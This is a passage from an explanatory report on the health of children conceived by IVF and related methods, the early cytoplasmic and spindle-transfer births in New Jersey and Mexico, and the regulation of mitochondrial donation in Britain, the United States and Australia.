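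In France, Rios and colleagues also counted children born after artificial insemination, in which a doctor places sperm in the womb and fertilisation happens inside the body. Major malformations affected 3.1 per cent of naturally conceived children, 3.7 per cent of those born after insemination, and 4.2 per cent of those born after IVF with a fresh embryo. The excess after insemination, which involves no embryo in a laboratory dish, was therefore about half the excess after fresh IVF. These are raw rates, and twins were common in both treated groups, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that neither the laboratory nor the parents account for the whole excess after IVF.

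*Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology* pooled 29 studies and found about 9 per cent more anomalies after ICSI than after conventional IVF. The difference is small and may be partly due to genetic problems passed on by men who need ICSI. The review *Imprinting Disorders and Epigenetic Alterations in Children Conceived by Assisted Reproductive Technologies* gives the rate of chromosome abnormalities as about 1 per cent after ICSI, 0.7 per cent after conventional IVF and 0.2 per cent after natural conception. The last figure must rest on a narrower definition than the one used in Schlesselman's surveys of newborns, which found abnormalities in 0.62 per cent.

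### Early birth, size and sibling comparisons

Children from assisted reproduction are more often premature, and twins again explain much of the difference. In France, 19 per cent of children from fresh embryos were born before 37 weeks, against 7 per cent of naturally conceived children, but 24 per cent of the fresh-embryo group came from multiple pregnancies. Singletons from assisted reproduction are also more often premature. Among about 4.5 million Nordic singletons in *The risk of Type 1 diabetes in children born after ART*, 7.8 per cent of those conceived through assisted reproduction were premature, against 4.6 per cent of the others. Their average birth weights were 3,441 and 3,547 grams respectively.

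The mothers who had used assisted reproduction were also four years older on average than the other mothers, which would tend to make outcomes worse, but they were better educated and about half as likely to smoke. Researchers can adjust for differences that the registers record, but not for an unrecorded cause of infertility. As Schlesselman noted in 1979, assigning couples at random to IVF or natural conception would be unethical and unworkable.

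Comparing siblings avoids part of this problem. A child conceived by IVF and a naturally conceived sibling have the same mother, usually the same father, and much the same background. Purkayastha and colleagues studied hospital admissions soon after birth for conditions that arise around the time of delivery, comparing children from assisted reproduction with both unrelated children and naturally conceived siblings. Singletons from assisted reproduction had 1.30 times the risk of unrelated children, but 0.97 times the risk of their siblings (interval 0.84 to 1.12). Something about the families, rather than the treatment, probably caused most of the extra admissions.

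Purkayastha and colleagues describe a Nordic study of more than 33,000 families that had both IVF and naturally conceived children. It found that fresh transfers led more often to babies who were small for their stage of pregnancy, and frozen transfers to large ones, while both raised the risk of premature birth. These differences held between siblings as well as between unrelated children. The clearest evidence that the procedure itself affects the child comes from randomised trials, which have linked the composition of the culture fluid to birth weight and later growth. Clinics can assign embryos to fluids at random, so the parents' infertility cannot explain the difference.

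Sibling comparisons can also mislead, as Westvik-Johari and colleagues showed using deaths around birth. In 5.7 million Nordic singleton pregnancies, 0.68 per cent of those from assisted reproduction and 0.52 per cent of the rest ended in a stillbirth or a death in the first four weeks. After adjustment, the odds were 21 per cent higher with assisted reproduction. Between siblings, however, the odds appeared to be 64 per cent lower with assisted reproduction. Such a large protective effect is implausible, because the treatment makes babies arrive early.

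The explanation lies in how such families come about:

1. A couple conceive naturally and the baby dies.
2. They are more likely to try again than a couple whose baby survived.
3. They are also more likely to use IVF the second time.
4. That baby, like most babies, lives.

A comparison of deaths within families uses only families in which one child died and another lived, so couples with this history dominate the result. When the researchers compared second pregnancies among women with the same first experience, assisted reproduction was not consistently linked to a higher or lower risk of death. They concluded that its contribution remains unclear. The British result on admissions may be less affected by this bias, since parents are less likely to seek fertility treatment after a baby's hospital stay than after a baby's death. But the bias is still a reason not to treat a reassuring sibling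 comparison as conclusive.

### Cancer

Childhood cancer is so rare that only the largest registers include enough cases to reveal much about it. Rios and colleagues followed 8.5 million French children born between 2010 and 2021 and found no clear increase in cancer overall after assisted reproduction. The rates per million children per year were 164 after natural conception, 183 after a fresh transfer and 172 after a frozen one. The Nordic study *Cancer in children born after frozen-thawed embryo transfer* found much the same for assisted reproduction as a whole, with 193 cases per million per year against 167 after natural conception. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance.

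The findings on children born from frozen embryos remain unsettled. In a French study, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood leukaemia, was 1.61 times as frequent after frozen transfers as after natural conception. The estimate was based on 20 cases and corresponds to about 23 extra cases per million children per year. If that excess lasted ten years, it would mean roughly one additional case among 4,300 children. The confidence interval for the ratio was 1.04 to 2.50, and the study examined many cancers and several treatments, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

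*Speaking up for the safety of the children following frozen embryo transfer*, an article calling for caution, compares this French result with a Nordic increase of 1.65 times and calls the two very similar. They are less similar than they look, because the Nordic figure covers all cancers and the French one covers a single type of leukaemia. The French ratio for all cancers after frozen transfer was 1.02. The evidence does not show that freezing causes cancer, but it justifies continued monitoring and perhaps freezing all of a patient's embryos only when there is a medical reason, as the article recommends. Frozen transfers overtook fresh ones in France in 2020, so the question affects a growing number of children.

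### Health in later childhood and adulthood

Some effects could begin in the embryo and appear only years later. IVF and ICSI take place while the embryo is resetting the chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes are active. Errors in these marks cause a few rare growth disorders, including Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, in which a child grows too large, and Silver-Russell syndrome, in which growth is poor. The review of imprinting disorders reports that such errors have been linked most consistently with ICSI.

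Findings on the heart and blood vessels are more about measurements than disease. *Influence of Dietary Intake on Carotid Maximum Intima–Media Thickness in Children* summarises earlier studies that found higher blood pressure and fasting glucose, more body fat and poorer blood vessel function in children and adolescents from assisted reproduction. Researchers also measure the wall thickness of the carotid artery in the neck, because thickening is an early sign of hardening arteries. These differences might lead to more heart disease in middle age, or they might fade or never matter. These studies examine far fewer children than a register covers, and premature birth and low birth weight could account for some of the differences.

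No study can yet show how healthy people born from IVF will be in later life. Louise Brown turned 48 in July 2026, and nearly everyone else born from IVF is much younger. Most heart attacks, strokes and cancers occur after that age. In the French study, half the children from frozen transfers were followed for less than four and a half years.

### Consent, silence and missing children

Some families in follow-up studies move away or lose interest. A study will overstate the risk if families with a sick child are more willing than others to return for examinations, and understate it if they are less willing. Registers still count the families who drop out, but they depend on rules about who may link the records.

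In Britain, researchers could use the HFEA's records of patients treated before October 2009 unless the patient objected. Patients treated since then have had to agree in advance. Few did, and the share varied between clinics, which made the later data so unreliable that Purkayastha and colleagues ended their cohort with births in 2009. The patient agrees or refuses, usually before there is a child. The change gave patients more control over their records but weakened the evidence about children conceived since, who had no say in the decision. The law also excluded all children conceived with donated eggs or sperm from the study.

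Contacting the children is also difficult, because some parents never tell a child about the IVF and a letter inviting a teenager to a study could reveal it. Purkayastha and colleagues judged the treatment too personal to contact families about, and worked from records alone. This protects the family's privacy, but a person can be part of such a study for years without knowing it, and so cannot object or report a problem that never led to a hospital stay.

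## Births outside a licensing system: New Jersey 1997–2001 and Mexico 2016

Between 1996 and 2001, the fertility clinic at Saint Barnabas Medical Center in Livingston, New Jersey, injected small amounts of cytoplasm from donors' eggs into the eggs of women whose IVF had repeatedly failed. Cytoplasm is everything in a cell outside the nucleus, including the mitochondria, so a child could inherit mitochondrial DNA from two women. The first child was born in 1997. No US body licensed the method, and the country had no register like those in the Nordic countries that would have let researchers trace the children.

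### Cytoplasmic transfer at Saint Barnabas

The patients had been through nearly five IVF attempts on average. Most of them produced plenty of eggs, and the eggs fertilised normally, but the embryos developed badly and did not implant. The embryologist Jacques Cohen and his colleagues suspected that the eggs' cytoplasm lacked something, though they did not know what. They adapted ICSI, the single-sperm method, to supply it:

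1. An embryologist draws one of the partner's sperm into a fine needle.
2. The embryologist pushes the needle into the donor's egg, keeping away from its chromosomes, and sucks up about a tenth of the cytoplasm. Cohen put this at some 10,000 mitochondria.
3. The embryologist injects the sperm and the cytoplasm together into the patient's egg.
4. Culture and transfer follow as in IVF.

According to the hospital's 2016 press release, carried by wallstreet-online, 33 couples made 37 attempts and 14 became pregnant. One pregnancy ended before a heartbeat appeared, and the other 13 couples had 17 babies. In 2002 Cohen had reported 28 patients and 33 attempts for the same 17 babies. Four of the babies were quadruplets, born after the team transferred four embryos to one woman. Cohen later said they should have transferred only two or so.

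More than a third of the attempts led to a birth, which seems high for women with such a history, but the team had no control group. Some of the Saint Barnabas couples might have succeeded with one more round of ordinary IVF. At a public FDA meeting in May 2002, one participant recalled a woman who had twins on her 19th attempt, at a different clinic, after 18 failed attempts in Israel (*Biological Response Modifiers Advisory Committee*, 2002). Cohen called the Saint Barnabas results only suggestive.

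Two fetuses had only one sex chromosome, an X, which causes Turner syndrome. The first pregnancy ended in an early miscarriage at the end of 1998. A few months later, amniocentesis found the same abnormality in one fetus of a twin pregnancy. Relias Media's *Conception at any cost*, a trade-press report from 2001, relays an allegation in the *Washington Post* that the researchers had failed to report these two cases among 18 fetuses. Cohen told the 2002 meeting that his team had published them and had gone back to the hospital's IRB so that later patients would hear about them.

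Cohen also pointed out that this is the most common chromosome abnormality of early pregnancy, and that statisticians had told him there might or might not be a problem. A rough calculation shows why they could not decide. If one fetus in 50 naturally has the abnormality, a group of 18 would include two or more cases about 5 per cent of the time. If the natural rate is one in 100, the figure falls to 1.4 per cent. These probabilities are low enough to justify concern, but two cases of some other abnormality would have caused the same alarm, so coincidence remains a reasonable explanation.

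The team also looked for the donors' mtDNA, and Cohen gave the meeting these results:

| Sample | Number tested | Donor mtDNA found |
|---|---|---|
| Cells from amniocentesis | 10 | 3 |
| Placenta | 13 | 3 |
| Blood at about one year | 2 | 2 |

The team planned blood tests at one year only for babies who had tested positive at birth, so the last row does not show that every child was heteroplasmic. The original method could also miss low levels of donor mtDNA, so the first two rows do not show that the rest had none. The amount of cytoplasm injected was a poor guide to how much donor mtDNA a child would carry. The team had injected only about a tenth of an egg's cytoplasm, but a more sensitive test later found that donor mitochondria made up as much as half of the total in blood at birth.

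*Mitochondria in human offspring derived from ooplasmic transplantation* (2001), the paper on the two one-year-olds, put the number of births worldwide at nearly 30 and called the result the first case of human germline genetic modification, meaning a change that later generations can inherit. Cohen told the meeting that three of the paper's four authors rejected that wording. A girl with donor mtDNA in her eggs could still pass it on to her children.

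### Who reviewed the work, and on what evidence

Cohen's team approached the Saint Barnabas IRB in 1995 and began treating patients the next year. The team contacted the board again after the chromosome findings and after the discovery of donor mtDNA. This was more review than some new fertility methods received, but it depended on one hospital's board and on what the investigators submitted.

The consent forms mentioned heteroplasmy only from 1999. Cohen's defence was that a clinic can tell patients about it only once it has been found. But the Jones Institute in Virginia, which tried the same technique, warned couples in its consent form from the start that genetic material from the donor, including mtDNA, might reach the child, with unknown effects. It gave this warning even though a mitochondrial geneticist had wrongly assured its embryologist, Susan Lanzendorf, that so few mitochondria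 could not be passed on.

The animal evidence was thin. Lanzendorf traced her institute's interest to a 1990 monkey study in which cytoplasm from mature eggs seemed to help eggs that had matured in a dish. Thirteen per cent of the injected eggs led to pregnancies, while none of the controls did. But the women in New Jersey and Virginia had eggs that matured normally in the body, so the study addressed a different problem. Lanzendorf did not know how many eggs it had used and could find no mention of live births. When the committee's chair asked why anyone would offer the procedure on such data, Lanzendorf agreed that nothing yet showed whether it helped.

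Cohen had better evidence on the narrower question of mixing mitochondria. A laboratory in Quebec had bred mice with two kinds of mtDNA for 15 generations, apparently without developmental problems. His own group had 12 mice from a related experiment. The oldest, at 30 months in May 2002, must have been born in late 1999, two years after the first child.

The Oldham team had also gone ahead without good primate data, but by the mid-1990s primate centres could carry out IVF in monkeys, and Lanzendorf thought the centres could have done the necessary experiments. Nobody had done them, partly for lack of money. Cohen said that no government funding was available and that treatment fees paid for the research. A clinic funded this way can more easily afford to treat patients than to run a long animal study.

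### The FDA's letter of 2001

By 2001 the method was spreading. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, knew of at least 23 children born there after cytoplasmic transfer. Three clinics had published results, and FDA staff found five more advertising the procedure online.

On 6 July 2001 the FDA (2001) wrote to practitioners, claiming jurisdiction over human cells that receive genetic material by any means other than the union of egg and sperm nuclei. It named egg cytoplasm as an example because it contains mtDNA. Using such cells in people now counted as a clinical investigation and required an investigational new drug application (IND). In an IND, investigators explain how they will prepare the product, what evidence they have that it is safe and how they will protect participants. They may not start until the IND is in effect.

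The letter did not ban cytoplasmic transfer, but Saint Barnabas stopped treating patients and never pursued an IND, citing a lack of funding in its press release. At the 2002 meeting, the FDA asked its advisers whether the existing data justified clinical trials. According to *FDA acknowledges dangers of "de facto germline gene transfer" in fertility treatment*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a US advocacy group, the agency would not allow the procedure until more preclinical work was done.

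Pamela Madsen of the American Infertility Association told the meeting that the data sets were small because the FDA had stopped the research. The halt did keep the numbers low, but more such births would have helped only if someone had also recruited a comparison group and got the families to agree to long-term checks. The clinics had done neither in the previous five years.

The FDA's action also had a drawback that Madsen did not mention. It dealt with new patients, but the 17 children already born in New Jersey still needed follow-up. After the programme closed, that follow-up depended on the clinic's initiative and the parents' goodwill.

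### What the parents reported in 2016

By May 2002 Cohen's team had done some paediatric follow-up on 13 of the 17 babies. Some families lived abroad and others were not interested, although Cohen said the team had tried to be "quite forceful with them". One boy had been diagnosed at 18 months with pervasive developmental disorder, a condition on the autism spectrum. The Jones Institute had one successful pregnancy, which produced twins. Their parents declined genetic tests because the children, then three or four years old, seemed perfectly healthy.

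The next results came fourteen years later. For *A limited survey-based uncontrolled follow-up study of children born after ooplasmic transplantation*, Chen, Pascale and colleagues sent the Saint Barnabas parents a questionnaire about pregnancy, birth, health, school performance and what they had told their children. Cohen co-wrote the paper with four people who worked at the clinic. Twelve of the 13 couples replied. They had 13 of the 17 children, plus a twin from an ordinary donor egg, whom the researchers also included.

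The parents described healthy teenagers with good to excellent grades. One child had chronic migraines, two had mild asthma, and three each had minor problems with their eyesight or skin. The boy with the early diagnosis had shown no later symptoms. The thirteenth couple, the parents of the quadruplets, refused repeated requests, and doctors knew only that all four were alive and in high school (Medical Xpress, 2016).

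This is evidence against the worst fears, because any parent would have noticed a severe mitochondrial disease in early childhood. But 13 children are too few to exclude even a large risk: if one child in ten developed a serious illness by the mid-teens, a group of 13 would still have a 25 per cent chance of including none. The missing family adds to the uncertainty because its quadruplets made up nearly a quarter of the children, and quadruplets are usually born early, which brings its own risks. Chen and colleagues stated that their approach carried a high risk of bias.

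A questionnaire also could not answer the most interesting scientific question, whether the donor's share of mtDNA had risen or fallen as the children grew. That required blood or other tissue. One couple had told their child about the egg donor, one more intended to, six were undecided and four said they would not. Chen and colleagues thought this secrecy might lead parents to refuse clinical tests, since a teenager would want to know what the tests were for.

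### The embryo that went to Mexico

Cohen told the FDA's advisers in 2002 that replacing all of an egg's cytoplasm might one day prevent mitochondrial disease. John Zhang, who ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, led the team that reported the first birth from an attempt to do this. The mother carried a mtDNA variant that causes Leigh syndrome, a severe brain disease that often kills in early childhood. She was healthy, but she had lost two children to the disease and had four miscarriages, according to the review *Three-parent babies*.

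Zhang's team rebuilt five eggs by maternal spindle transfer (MST) and fertilised them in New York. Four grew into blastocysts, but only one had normal chromosomes. The team froze that embryo and sent it to Mexico for transfer to the uterus. Progress Educational Trust's *Method behind first successful mitochondrial replacement therapy revealed* says that the purpose was to avoid US federal regulations, and notes a legal analysis suggesting that the procedure may have broken Mexican regulations.

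The public first heard of the birth through the press in 2016. *Live Birth Derived From Oocyte Spindle Transfer To Prevent Mitochondrial Disease* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported that the harmful variant made up 5.7 per cent of the mtDNA in the embryo sample and between 2.36 and 9.23 per cent in the tissues tested from the newborn boy. In his dead siblings the figure had been above 95 per cent. The boy was healthy at seven months.

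The result looks like a success for this family, but the evidence comes from only one child. His levels of the mother's mtDNA already differed about fourfold between tissues and could increase later, and nobody takes samples from the brain or heart of a healthy baby. Zhang and colleagues called long-term follow-up crucial, but the parents reportedly decided against further mtDNA tests unless the boy needed them for medical reasons. Their choice is defensible, since a test would do little for a healthy child. However, it would leave other families considering the procedure with no later measurement from the first child born from it.

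David Clancy of Lancaster University said in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study explaining technique behind first mitochondrial replacement therapy baby* that one could reasonably regard the case as an experiment on a child who could not consent. The same is true of every first birth by a new method. A more specific complaint against Zhang is that he sought the FDA's view only after the embryo had left the country.

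In April 2016 his company asked the FDA for a meeting to discuss an investigational new drug application, and the FDA declined. Since December 2015, annual spending laws had barred the FDA from accepting applications for research that deliberately creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. In February 2016, the National Academies published a report on mitochondrial donation that the FDA had requested. It found that trials could be ethical under certain conditions, one of which was to transfer only male embryos at first, because men do not pass on their mtDNA.

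In August 2017 the FDA (2017) told Zhang in a letter that he had exported the embryo without meeting the requirements of any export exemption. He had promised not to use the technique again in the United States to support work abroad until the agency had authorised a trial, yet his companies still advertised it as a cure for mitochondrial disease and a solution to age-related infertility. The agency asked him to explain in writing how he would correct the violation, but its letter imposed no penalty and did not mention the child's future health. While the congressional bar lasted, the FDA could object to such a procedure but could not authorise a trial of it, so it could not require follow-up as a condition of a trial.

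## How the UK came to license mitochondrial donation

Britain's regulator, the HFEA, could authorise mitochondrial donation and attach conditions to it, which the FDA could not do while the congressional bar lasted. Parliament had set up the HFEA to deal with IVF, and the system was already 25 years old when mitochondrial donation came under it.

### The law that followed IVF

In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. The committee's 1984 report recommended that a statutory body license both, and that researchers keep no human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both recommendations in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created the HFEA. The authority licenses and inspects clinics, and its records of donors and children go back to 1991, according to a press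 statement from the HFEA (2025).

Section 13(5) of the Act forbids a clinic to treat a woman unless it has taken account of the welfare of any child who may be born as a result, and of any other child the birth may affect. Because the duty covers a child who "may be born", a British clinic must consider how the life of a child who does not yet exist is likely to go. It does not have to decide whether an embryo is a living individual, which is the difficulty in the US definition of a human subject.

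The section does not specify what the clinic should compare that life with. The clinic can compare an older brother or sister's prospects with and without the birth, but it cannot do this for the future child, who will not exist if it refuses treatment. The HFEA's guidance therefore sets a threshold, under which clinics should refuse treatment if they conclude that the child would be likely to suffer serious harm or neglect. A threshold works even where the alternative is never to exist, because the clinic judges only the life in prospect. But the guidance is mainly about parents, such as those with a history of violence or drug abuse, and is little help in judging a laboratory technique.

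Section 3ZA of the Act, which Parliament added in 2008, lets clinics place in a woman only eggs and embryos with unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. It also allows regulations to make an exception for a process designed to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Parliament thus provided for mitochondrial donation years before anyone was ready to offer it, but left the final vote on allowing it until later.

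### Research and review, 2005–2014

In 2005 the HFEA licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre to study pronuclear transfer (PNT) in human embryos, for laboratory research only. In 2010 the Newcastle researchers told the government that treatment would soon be ready and asked for regulations to permit it. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) records that the department then asked the HFEA to convene a panel of experts on safety and efficacy, and that the panel reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014.

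In 2011 the panel listed three experiments as critical:

- maternal spindle transfer (MST) in human eggs that researchers then fertilised with sperm, since earlier work had used artificial activation;
- a comparison of human PNT embryos with embryos from ordinary ICSI;
- PNT in monkeys, with proof that the offspring were normal.

By 2014 the panel no longer considered the monkey study critical or mandatory, but it still wanted more results from the other two. The MRC's referees had also asked for primate studies before IVF, and Edwards and Steptoe had gone ahead without them. The panel had better grounds than they did for not requiring the monkey study, because in 2009 a group in Oregon had reported healthy monkeys born after MST. But those births were weaker evidence about PNT, the technique Newcastle went on to use.

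The Department of Health stressed that the panel had found no evidence that either technique was unsafe. But nobody had yet followed the health of a child born from either one, so most kinds of harm could not have been detected.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a six-month inquiry in 2012. It concluded that families could ethically use the techniques if research showed they were acceptably safe and effective and the families had enough information and support. It wanted the first treatments to take place only within a research trial, at centres that specialised in mitochondrial disease.

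The HFEA consulted the public in the second half of 2012 through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings, a patient focus group and an online questionnaire. Overall, responses favoured allowing the techniques under careful regulation. In 2014 the Department of Health consulted on draft regulations and received 1,857 responses. Of these, 1,541 only stated support for or opposition to mitochondrial donation, many of them prompted by organised campaigns, so they were a poor measure of public opinion. Most of the 316 that addressed the details agreed with the draft, but opinion was evenly split on whether children should be able to learn who their donor was.

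### The 2015 Regulations

The government asked Parliament to vote before researchers had finished the experiments. It argued that families were waiting and that Parliament should have the chance to decide. On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. The House of Lords followed later that month, by 280 votes to 48 according to BioNews' *UK mitochondrial donation regulations introduced*. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* came into force on 29 October.

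Clinics could not yet treat patients, because Parliament had decided only that mitochondrial donation was acceptable in principle and had left the HFEA to decide when the evidence was good enough. This meant that MPs did not have to judge laboratory data, but also that they voted before the most worrying data had appeared.

The exception covered only PNT and MST, and only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Clinics could not use either technique to treat infertility, which had been the purpose of the cytoplasmic transfers in New Jersey. They also could not use polar body transfer, which moves the nuclear DNA contained in a polar body, a tiny cell that the egg sheds as it matures. The panel thought this method was promising because polar bodies contain very few mitochondria, so using them should reduce carryover.

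The regulations also limit what the child can learn about the donor. People born from ordinary egg donation in Britain can learn the donor's identity as adults, but those born from mitochondrial donation can get only limited information that does not identify her because, in the government's view, mtDNA powers cells and has no effect on appearance or personality. They also have no right to find out about other children from the same donor. The donor can withdraw her consent until embryologists put the parents' nuclear DNA into her egg or embryo.

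### What was still unknown in 2016

The panel reviewed the evidence a fourth time in 2016, this time to advise the HFEA on whether to allow treatment. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) found that researchers had largely carried out the experiments it had asked for. Carryover was below 1 per cent in embryos made by MST and mostly below 2 per cent in those made by PNT. In the PNT embryos, the researchers also detected no increase in chromosome errors and no disturbance of gene activity.

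The new experiments also showed reversal, a later rise in the mother's mtDNA, which the panel had mentioned only as a theoretical possibility in 2014. Three groups had grown stem cells from the embryos. In most cell lines the mother's mtDNA stayed low or disappeared, but it rose in one of eight lines in the first study, one of five in the second and three of 18 in the third, sometimes to nearly 100 per cent. The panel could not explain the rise or tell whether it would also happen in a fetus. If it did, a child could be born with the disease the procedure was meant to prevent.

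The panel had direct evidence from only two pregnancies, both from work by John Zhang and his colleagues. The first, after the Mexican transfer, produced a boy who was three months old at the time of the report the panel considered. His apparent good health reassured the panel, although Zhang's team had not yet published the full details. The second was a PNT pregnancy in an infertile woman. Doctors transferred five embryos, which led to a triplet pregnancy, and then reduced it to twins. Both twins died in mid-pregnancy, probably because of complications of the multiple pregnancy. Neither had detectable mtDNA from the mother.

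The panel also compared mitochondrial donation with preimplantation genetic testing, in which clinics already transferred embryos with much higher levels of a harmful variant. It listed 11 births after such testing. One child came from a transfer of two embryos with levels of 53 and 59 per cent, and had 63 per cent at birth. Another came from an embryo with 12 per cent and had 15 per cent in cheek cells at birth, but about 52 per cent in urine cells six weeks later. Doctors and parents had therefore already accepted a larger known risk than carryover seemed to pose. But reversal could still be worse than the ordinary drift seen after testing, because a donation embryo contains mtDNA from two women, and one kind may replicate faster than the other.

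Another concern was that the donor's mtDNA might work badly with the parents' nuclear DNA. When researchers used PNT to combine the DNA of two mouse subspecies, one combination produced a single live pup from 359 embryos. Embryos with the reverse combination developed almost normally, though the males were less fertile. The mtDNA of the two subspecies differed at 391 positions, whereas that of two people typically differs at about 45 and sometimes at about 100. The panel judged the risk in humans to be theoretical but advised clinics to consider matching the donor's type of mtDNA to the mother's as a precaution.

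The panel considered advising the HFEA to wait until researchers understood reversal. It rejected this as too cautious, reasoning that the need was real, the risk might be small, and prenatal tests could help manage it. The last reason is the weakest, because women could refuse the tests, the samples might not reflect levels in the child's organs, and after a bad result a couple could only choose whether to continue the pregnancy.

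*Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (Barton, 2016) records a stronger argument. The panel's chair, the geneticist Andy Greenfield, told the HFEA that further work on stem cells might not explain reversal in embryos, and that learning more would require clinical data. Such data could come only from pregnancies and children. If he was right, waiting would have delayed the first births without making them much safer, but the first families would be providing research evidence as well as receiving treatment.

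There was therefore a strong case for the formal trial the Nuffield Council had proposed, but the panel recommended a "clinical risk reduction treatment" instead. It advised clinics to encourage families to take part in long-term follow-up, whereas the Nuffield Council had wanted parents to agree to follow-up as a condition of entering the trial.

All ten HFEA members at the December meeting voted to approve, and the two who were absent had sent their agreement. They limited treatment to women for whom preimplantation genetic testing would be inappropriate or unlikely to work. The minutes describe this limit as an ethical decision, since no evidence suggested that donation was safer or more effective in these women. They had the most to gain because they had no other way to have a genetically related child with a low risk of the disease.

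### Permission for a clinic, an embryologist and a patient

A clinic first applies to the HFEA's Licence Committee, which examines its staff, equipment and experience. The clinic must also show that the embryologists who will do the transfers are skilled enough. In December 2016 the HFEA agreed these standards, subject to final wording:

- more than 70 per cent of embryos survive the procedure;
- the share that become blastocysts is at least half of that in untouched embryos;
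- carryover averages no more than 2 per cent, and exceeds 10 per cent in no embryo.

These figures measure how well an embryologist handles an embryo. An embryologist who meets all of them could still produce an embryo in which reversal later occurs.

Newcastle received the first clinic licence on 16 March 2017, according to Grant's *U.K. Moves Forward With Three-Parent IVF*. That was twelve years after the research licence and nearly seventeen months after the regulations came into force.

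Each patient then needs approval from the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee. The flow charts that guide its members, *PGT-M* (2025), take them through these questions:

1. Does the clinic's licence cover the technique it plans to use, and will only an embryologist named on the licence carry it out?
2. Is there a particular risk that this woman's eggs or embryos have abnormal mitochondria because of faults in mtDNA?
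3. Is there a significant risk that a person with those abnormalities would develop serious mitochondrial disease?
4. Would preimplantation genetic testing be inappropriate for her, or unlikely to succeed?

The members consider evidence from the clinic and from an independent expert. They can approve the application, refuse it with reasons, or adjourn to get more information. An approval covers only the named woman's eggs.

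The second and third questions come from the regulations, which only Parliament can change. The fourth comes from the HFEA's 2016 decision, and the HFEA could relax it by changing its own guidance. The panel expected that the HFEA might do so if the first children did well.

None of the four questions is about how likely the procedure is to harm the child it creates. The second and third concern the disease that a child conceived without donation might have. The HFEA dealt with the risks of the technique in 2016, for all patients together, and the committee decides whether this woman's need is great enough to justify them. This division of work is reasonable while the evidence about risk is the same for everyone, but it means that new evidence about the children will not affect later approvals unless the HFEA reopens its general decision.

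The committee had approved 32 patients by 10 May 2023 and 35 by 1 July 2025, or about four a year since the clinic was licensed. The Department of Health had cited researchers' estimate of 10 to 20 families a year at first, rising to about 80. With fewer patients, fewer children are exposed to an unproven method, but useful evidence about its safety takes longer to gather.

### Objections and replies

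Some opponents objected to any inheritable change. In 2014 the Center for Genetics and Society, the US advocacy group that published *"3-Person IVF" Update Reveals How Little We Know*, sent the HFEA a letter from 53 scholars, scientists and campaigners. The group regarded the proposal as an exception to a ban on inheritable genetic modification, and thought the evidence for it was thin. *A Note on Mitochondrial Donation*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, argued that the techniques cure no existing person and create unnecessary risks for the people they produce and for their descendants.

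The Nuffield Council accepted that mitochondrial donation would be a form of germline therapy but still defended it. The HFEA's panel argued that if the techniques proved safe, they might be better than embryo testing for later generations as well as for the child. A girl born after testing may carry a moderate level of the harmful variant and pass on a higher level to her children, whereas a girl born after donation should start with very little. Reversal, a later rise in the level of the harmful variant, could remove that advantage, so the argument depends on whether reversal occurs, which the panel could not determine in 2016.

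David Clancy, who later criticised the Mexican case, raised a more practical objection in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to HFEA decision*. A woman can avoid passing on the disease by using a donor's egg in ordinary IVF, or by adopting. Mitochondrial donation adds a genetic link between mother and child, and since the technique carries some risk, the HFEA must have put a value on that link.

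Supporters did not dispute the facts. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*, its president, Robert Lechler, replied that for many couples this was the only chance of a biologically related child free from mitochondrial disease. That is true, and the wish for such a child deserves respect. But Clancy was right that someone had to weigh it against the risk. The minutes of the December 2016 meeting record no discussion of ordinary egg donation. The panel had recommended treatment where there were "no acceptable alternatives", which makes sense only if egg donation is not counted as an acceptable alternative.

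Doubts about the evidence continued after the Newcastle team published its first results in 2025. Joanna Poulton, an Oxford specialist in mitochondrial genetics, told the Science Media Centre that the study did not make clear whether donation had any advantage over embryo testing. The two groups of patients differed because the HFEA's rules reserve donation for women whom testing is unlikely to help, so comparing the groups cannot show which method would be better for the same woman.

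Critics also complained that the public learned very little for years. The HFEA confirmed in May 2023 that a small number of babies had been born, after *The Guardian* made a freedom of information request. It said the Newcastle team hoped to publish shortly, but the papers did not appear until July 2025. A commentary on the news site Editorji, *UK achieves 8 healthy births with mitochondrial donation*, asked how many women had applied, why the committee had refused some of them, and why only 22 of 32 approved patients had gone ahead. The HFEA's 2025 statement puts the number who had PNT at 25.

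The HFEA responds that it publishes the committee's decisions on its website, edited where necessary to protect patients. It has good reason to be careful, because its members worried in 2016 that, with so few patients and donors, a donor might recognise a child if the parents spoke to the media. That risk justifies withholding a family's details, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing regular totals of births, lost pregnancies and children under follow-up.

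### How the American and Australian rules differ

The American ban lapses each year unless Congress renews it. Britain's ban is permanent but includes a way to make exceptions, so British researchers could work towards a known series of decisions. Even with good evidence, an American team would have no one to submit it to.

The National Academies' advice to transfer only male embryos at first would have made the American system more cautious than the British one in one respect, because any mistake would end with the first generation. But the policy would not protect the boys themselves, and it would rule out about half the embryos of women who may have very few. Embryologists would also have to remove cells from each embryo to learn its sex, and the HFEA's panel had advised against routine testing of donation embryos partly because sampling might damage them further. British law was another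 obstacle, since it allows clinics to test for sex only to avoid a serious condition that affects one sex more than the other.

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 through Maeve's Law, named after Maeve Hood, a girl with Leigh syndrome. Its government could build on British work. The *MDEWC statement to the CEO*, an expert committee's report to the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's main medical research funder, examines the HFEA's reviews and the research published since 2016. A clinic needs a licence from the NHMRC's Embryo Research Licensing Committee, and the tests for each patient closely resemble the British ones. According to the NHMRC's *Mitochondrial donation supplementary section ART guidelines*, the committee must be satisfied that other techniques would be inappropriate or unlikely to succeed. Australia has written this requirement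 into statute, so its regulator cannot relax it as the HFEA could.

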